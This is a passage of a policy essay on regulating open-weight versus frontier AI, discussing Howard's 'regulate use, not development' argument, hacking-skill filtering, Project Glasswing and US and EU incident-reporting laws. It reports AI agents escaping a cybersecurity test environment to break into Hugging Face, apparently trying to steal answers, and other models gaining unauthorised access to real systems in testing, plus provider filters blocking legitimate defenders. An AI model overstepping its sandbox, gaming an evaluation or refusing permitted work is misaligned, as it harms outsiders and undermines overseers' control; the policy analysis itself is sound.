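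Moonshot applied the idea to a much larger model in October 2026. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed hacking material from the training text and from the practice exercises used in later training, while keeping general programming skills. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81%, and the earlier K3 solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Filtering probably works less well here because finding software flaws draws on ordinary programming ability, while the biology questions depend more on particular facts.

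Moonshot told reporters that it did not want its open releases to extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This is a marginal-risk standard, which judges a release by the danger it adds, so the result depends heavily on the baseline. K3.1 Pro is far more dangerous than K3, but the open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash had already scored 85.7% on the same test, so by that measure K3.1 Pro added little to what anyone could download. If every developer compares its model with the latest open rival, open models can become very dangerous through a series of releases that each seem to add little risk.

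Filtering also has a drawback that follows from Howard's argument, because it would deny the same knowledge to attackers and to the bioweapons experts he wants to equip. The experts could restore some of it by supplying documents in the prompt, but so could an attacker who had the documents.

### The dispute of July 2026

The best example so far for Howard's side comes from July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's servers. The company's engineers needed to reconstruct what it had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading closed models. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The engineers then ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what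 would usually take days. No stolen passwords or other sensitive data had to leave the company.

OpenAI then announced that the intruders had been two of its own models, Sherman (2026) reports in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, concluded that closed models had carried out the attack and then failed the defenders, and that an open model had rescued them. Hugging Face was more careful, advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines but saying that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The incident shows that defenders sometimes need a model without filters, but not how much the same model would help criminals.

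The wider dispute began when K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The US government considered restricting Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against such restrictions. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August.

The signatories repeat several of Howard's arguments. They point to the success of open-source software, say that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and warn that a few closed models would create single points of failure and leave critical technology with a few providers. They also say transparency can be more secure than obscurity. They admit that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but think prohibition is the wrong response.

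Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed, although employees of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind had helped write the white paper three years earlier. Google and OpenAI initially abstained, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign, and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused it of using safety to protect its business.

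Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days after the letter. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about criminals. He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but he denied that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

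His example was that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. He wanted developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and to base the decision to release them on the results.

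Amodei disputes a stronger claim than the signatories make, since they write only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. But his example exposes a gap in their case, because they discuss defence against hackers and offer nothing comparable for biology. They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas he wants evidence before release. If nobody can recall a model, waiting for demonstrated harm means acting too late to stop it spreading. Tests before release may also miss abilities that users later find.

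Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI risk, defends waiting before banning open models in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He says he is neutral on open weights and doubts that they can last, but he thinks their supporters deserve a chance to prove him wrong. Open models could let people own their AI instead of depending on a company's permission. He expects criminals to do limited damage first, and governments to impose a ban quickly afterwards. He acknowledges the strongest objection, that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so there may be no small attack before a very large one. A ban imposed after the first attack would also leave the model used in that attack on people's computers, even though it would stop new releases.

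### Giving defenders a head start

Developers can also give a dangerous model to selected defenders before others get anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company did this in April 2026. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, to the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million worth of free use. This resembles the delayed disclosure in the white paper's analogy, in that defenders use the delay to repair software that the model could attack.

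The model found thousands of serious flaws. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Both programs are open source, so anyone could have inspected the code. These cases count against the simple idea that flaws will be found if many people can look for them, but they support Howard's belief that defenders achieve far more with the best AI.

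By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching what the model found. Attackers can still exploit a flaw that has been found but not fixed, so giving the model to more people would help only if they could also repair flaws.

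Project Glasswing is a better answer to O'Keefe's question than either universal access or a permanent ban, at least for hacking. Its main drawback, as Howard would expect, is that a company decides who counts as a defender. In June, when Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In October it opened a larger programme that security professionals can apply to, with three levels of access. With approval, Hugging Face's engineers would have had fewer requests blocked, but they would still have had to send their logs to an outside company.

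The head start is also short. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. That may be long enough to patch the most important software, but Amodei thinks a defence against an engineered virus would take years.

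## Regulating the use of models instead of their development

Howard wants governments to regulate the use of AI models but not their training. He credits the idea to Alex Engler, a technology policy analyst who had argued for regulating harmful applications rather than open-source models. Howard defines development as training a model. Use begins when someone makes the model part of a system that can do something, for example in medicine. A model by itself is a mathematical function that turns one set of numbers into another. He concludes that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". He adds in a footnote that developers should still think about ethics but need not ensure safety at this stage.

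### Howard's four tools

The first way to regulate use is through liability. People who do harm with a general-purpose tool are held liable, but the toolmaker isn't, unless it was negligent or contributed directly to the harm. This works well against companies, which have money to lose and can be found. It does little to deter terrorists, and no court could compensate for the damage from a pandemic.

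Howard also supports the European Commission's original plan of stricter rules for high-risk applications. He wants anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure to have to disclose it, and some connections to require safety checks and audits beforehand. He would accept some regulation of development too, in the form of rules requiring developers to publish how they built their models and datasets. He compares these disclosures to nutrition labels.

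Howard's last tool is to harden infrastructure. If someone could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a dangerous pathogen, Howard would secure the printers. He expects AI to help find such weak points, because "if AI can't identify it, then it can't use it". But defenders would have to find and fix every serious weakness before attackers find even one. Howard admits that securing all the printers would be a big job, though smaller than restricting all the world's computers. Supervising the few companies that train frontier models is a more relevant comparison, and it is a smaller job than either.

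Governments could regulate both the use and the development of models. Anderljung and colleagues also want DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for worrying sequences, and they welcome similar efforts.

### Why the white paper starts earlier

Anderljung and colleagues think rules for particular sectors are useful but will probably miss some of the most severe risks. A hospital regulator can control how hospitals use a model, but not how a criminal or a hostile government uses it. Howard complains that they merely assume these remaining risks are "likely" and do not study them further. They do not estimate how much risk sector rules would miss, but such rules would clearly miss some.

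"Frontier AI Regulation" gives several reasons for licensing development as well as deployment. A model can be stolen before its release. Developers also use models internally and have paid workers test them, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some models may never be released, because the developer uses them to create other products. A development licence could therefore require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training begins.

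Howard's charge of a non-sequitur concerns a different passage, in which the white paper says that capabilities are hard to predict without intensive testing, so rules that do not require enough testing before deployment may fail to stop deployed models from posing severe risks. Howard replies that this does not follow, because a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it. But the passage is about deployed models, which people do use, so its conclusion does follow. The passage would not justify licensing training, but the white paper argues for that separately, on the grounds that models could be stolen or used internally.

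Howard's inference has a gap, because an activity that is harmless in itself can still create a danger that justifies rules. The US requires registration for dangerous pathogens for this reason. A pathogen in a locked freezer hurts nobody, but someone could steal it or let it escape.

### Models that broke into real systems during tests

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was the most important test so far of the distinction between regulating use and regulating development. OpenAI's own models carried out the intrusion after escaping the environment where they were taking a cybersecurity test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 AI agents took part and were essentially trying to steal the answers. Hugging Face had to investigate and contain a real intrusion. It caused no physical damage, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes, and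 the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. This is close to the situation the white paper described, except that no person set out to misuse the model.

Anthropic then searched its own records. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), models including Mythos 5 had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. SecurityWeek reports that the company first found three cases and later a fourth, from January 2026. The fourth involved an early checkpoint (a version saved during training) of Claude Opus 4.6.

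SecurityWeek adds that Anthropic's first review missed some of the affected transcripts. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR, which is now investigating the incidents. Mission Local reports that AI systems at Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and that Reuters tied OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website.

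These tests count as use under Howard's definition because the developers had connected the models to tools that let them act. His premise therefore still holds. But use now begins inside the developer's company, before release, so regulating it means regulating much of what he calls development.

Training raises a harder problem for the premise that models cause harm only when they are used. Developers now train models partly by letting them practise tasks with real software tools, and LawAI says that agents have compromised outside systems during training as well as evaluations. If this practice counts as use, developing a model includes using it and can be harmful. If it does not count, the premise is false. The distinction between development and use made more sense in 2023, when a model in training mostly produced text.

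Howard's disclosure rule would probably not have helped in July, because OpenAI did not decide to connect its models to Hugging Face, and LawAI says Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law. Liability is more promising. LawAI thinks prosecutors could argue that the US computer-crime statute covers such incidents, although courts would have to settle difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility. LawAI also wants Congress to extend the statute to developers and deployers who recklessly cause break-ins through AI agents. Howard could support this change because it would punish harmful conduct and require no licence. It would give developers a reason to be careful, but the state would still act only after a break-in, which is tolerable when the damage is as limited as it was in July.

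### The advice to wait

Howard also argued that governments had time. He quoted the policy analysts Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro, who compared fears about generative AI to earlier panics over the printing press and the phonograph and recommended temporarily pausing regulation aimed at generative AI. Waiting would let people learn about the technology and how society responds to it. Howard feared that bad rules might be impossible to undo. Anderljung and colleagues share some of this caution, warning that premature rules could become rigid and burden safety research.

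Howard supported his claim with a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI and Ari Allyn-Feuer of the drug company GSK. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), they considered AI able to do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less. They multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones held:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%.

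The first three numbers are for inventing the algorithms, getting AI to learn faster than people do, and running it for less than $25 an hour. The next two are for cheap robots and for enough chips and electricity. The rest are for avoiding delays from regulation, AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression.

Nobody can score this forecast until 2043, and cheap robots that can do most physical work don't exist yet. But the early conditions look much more likely than they did. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". Treating the first three conditions as certain and keeping the authors' other numbers would give about 10%, roughly 26 times the original estimate.

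Even if the forecast was right, it was a poor guide to when to regulate. A model could hack into a company or help someone make a weapon without being able to control robots or do most jobs cheaply, so these dangerous abilities could arrive decades before transformative AGI.

It is also in tension with the rest of the essay. Howard's main argument assumes that AI will become the most powerful technology in history, and he says that little would be lost if it doesn't. If the chance of such technology by 2043 is less than 1%, then the disaster he expects from licensing is also unlikely before then. He can answer that a bad law passed now might still be in force when the technology arrives. But waiting can also have irreversible effects, since nobody can recall a dangerous model after its weights have spread.

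### SB 1047

In 2024 Howard applied his argument to SB 1047, a California bill introduced by Senator Scott Wiener. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the bill as requiring developers of powerful models, and companies that rent computing power to them, to have safeguards against critical harms, and as creating a state body to oversee development.

Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, argued that the bill should "Focus on Usage, Not Development". He repeated that no maker of a general-purpose tool can rule out misuse, and added that if makers were liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to create such tools. He also objected to what small companies would have to spend on audits, fees and lawyers, and thought the bill defined a covered model too broadly. He proposed rules for areas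 such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, and funding for government expertise.

In June, Howard (2024) made almost the opposite complaint about the bill's coverage. He argued in *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047* that the bill "fails to cover anything" because it defined an AI model with wording meant for AI systems. He took the wording's origin as support for his recommendation to legislate for systems.

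Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. This objection is close to Howard's view. But Newsom did not accept the advice to wait, and agreed with Wiener that the state should act before a major catastrophe occurs.

According to Mission Local, the vetoed version of the bill would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener now says it would have covered the July intrusion. It is much less certain that it would have prevented the intrusion, since audits can miss things. Howard's objections about open-source developers and small companies don't apply to this case, because OpenAI is neither.

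### Open models in the final EU law

The EU's final AI Act, adopted in June 2024, is less strict about open models than the Parliament's draft was. Under Article 53, developers who publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence do not have to write most of the technical documentation. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption removes much of the burden on small volunteer projects, but it does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

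Those rules include reporting serious incidents, but LawAI points out that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for models. Howard had complained of much the same drafting error in SB 1047. The Act's definition includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects, so many cyberattacks might not qualify. The European Commission has said that serious cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidelines are not binding.

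The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies another gap, which is that the duties apply only once a developer has placed a model on the market. The model mainly responsible for the July intrusion was never placed on the market. OpenAI still reported the intrusion to the EU, and LawAI thinks the Act probably covered it anyway, because a second model involved was released to the public on 9 July. But a similar incident involving only internal models might go unreported.

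### State laws that require disclosure

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) explains that large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a report on each new frontier model before deploying it, including their risk assessment results, and must report safety incidents within 15 days. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* adds that they must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and describe how they protect unreleased weights. The revenue threshold addresses much of Howard's concern about small companies.

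SB 53 differs from a licence because a company that has published its report can release the model without waiting for approval, though the state can seek penalties afterwards. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers of the same size must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, though an auditor's report is not a permit to release a model. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

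These laws resemble the white paper's proposals on disclosure and auditing more than its licensing proposals. They also overlap with the disclosure Howard supports, although they apply to developers based on their size.

Disclosure laws only help if they cover the right incidents. A California official told lawmakers in August that the July intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Under that threshold, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls can count even without injury, but not during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, has a broader exemption. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that developers would have to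 disclose incidents only when they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing".

Such exemptions have a sensible purpose, since developers should not have to file a report every time they deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it. But they should not cover a test that harms outsiders. LawAI recommends that California require reports of any autonomous cyberattack by a model, whether or not harm results, and Newsom has ordered state agencies to propose changes to the law. This gives some support to Howard's view that lawmakers learn by waiting. It also supports passing a modest law early, because California already had SB 53 in place and could work on correcting it.

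### A power to block training

In November 2026 Amodei proposed federal legislation with risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on the speed of AI development. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that he suggested letting the government block training or releases. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

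A development licence would require a company to get the government's agreement before training a model, whereas a power to block training would let the company start unless the government objected. The difference would be small if officials reviewed a risk assessment before every large training run. They would then hold much of the power that Howard feared a licensing board would have.

The waiting period is closer to Howard's thinking because it restricts a use of the model. In June 2026, he proposed that the leading laboratory should not use its best model for frontier AI work, which would restrict the same use for longer.

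David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. In October he had attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it would eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley. The draft counted any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a frontier model. The white paper had put the cost of 10^26 FLOP at nearly $100 million or more, so 10^25 FLOP would cost around $10 million at the same prices, and less as computing gets cheaper. Many start-ups could afford that. Sacks has a point about the threshold, but lawmakers could fix it with a revenue test like SB 53's.

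His wider charge of regulatory capture is harder to judge. Anthropic could benefit from rules that its smaller rivals struggle to meet. But the waiting period would slow the leading companies most, and VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day. Their agreement does not rule out capture, since all the leading companies could gain from keeping newcomers out.

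*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objected to Amodei's earlier plan. Karpf wants AI companies regulated but does not trust the head of the company winning the race to design the rules. Howard's 2023 essay quotes Marietje Schaake making a similar argument for keeping chief executives away from AI regulation. She compared involving them to letting banks decide for themselves how to prevent money laundering.
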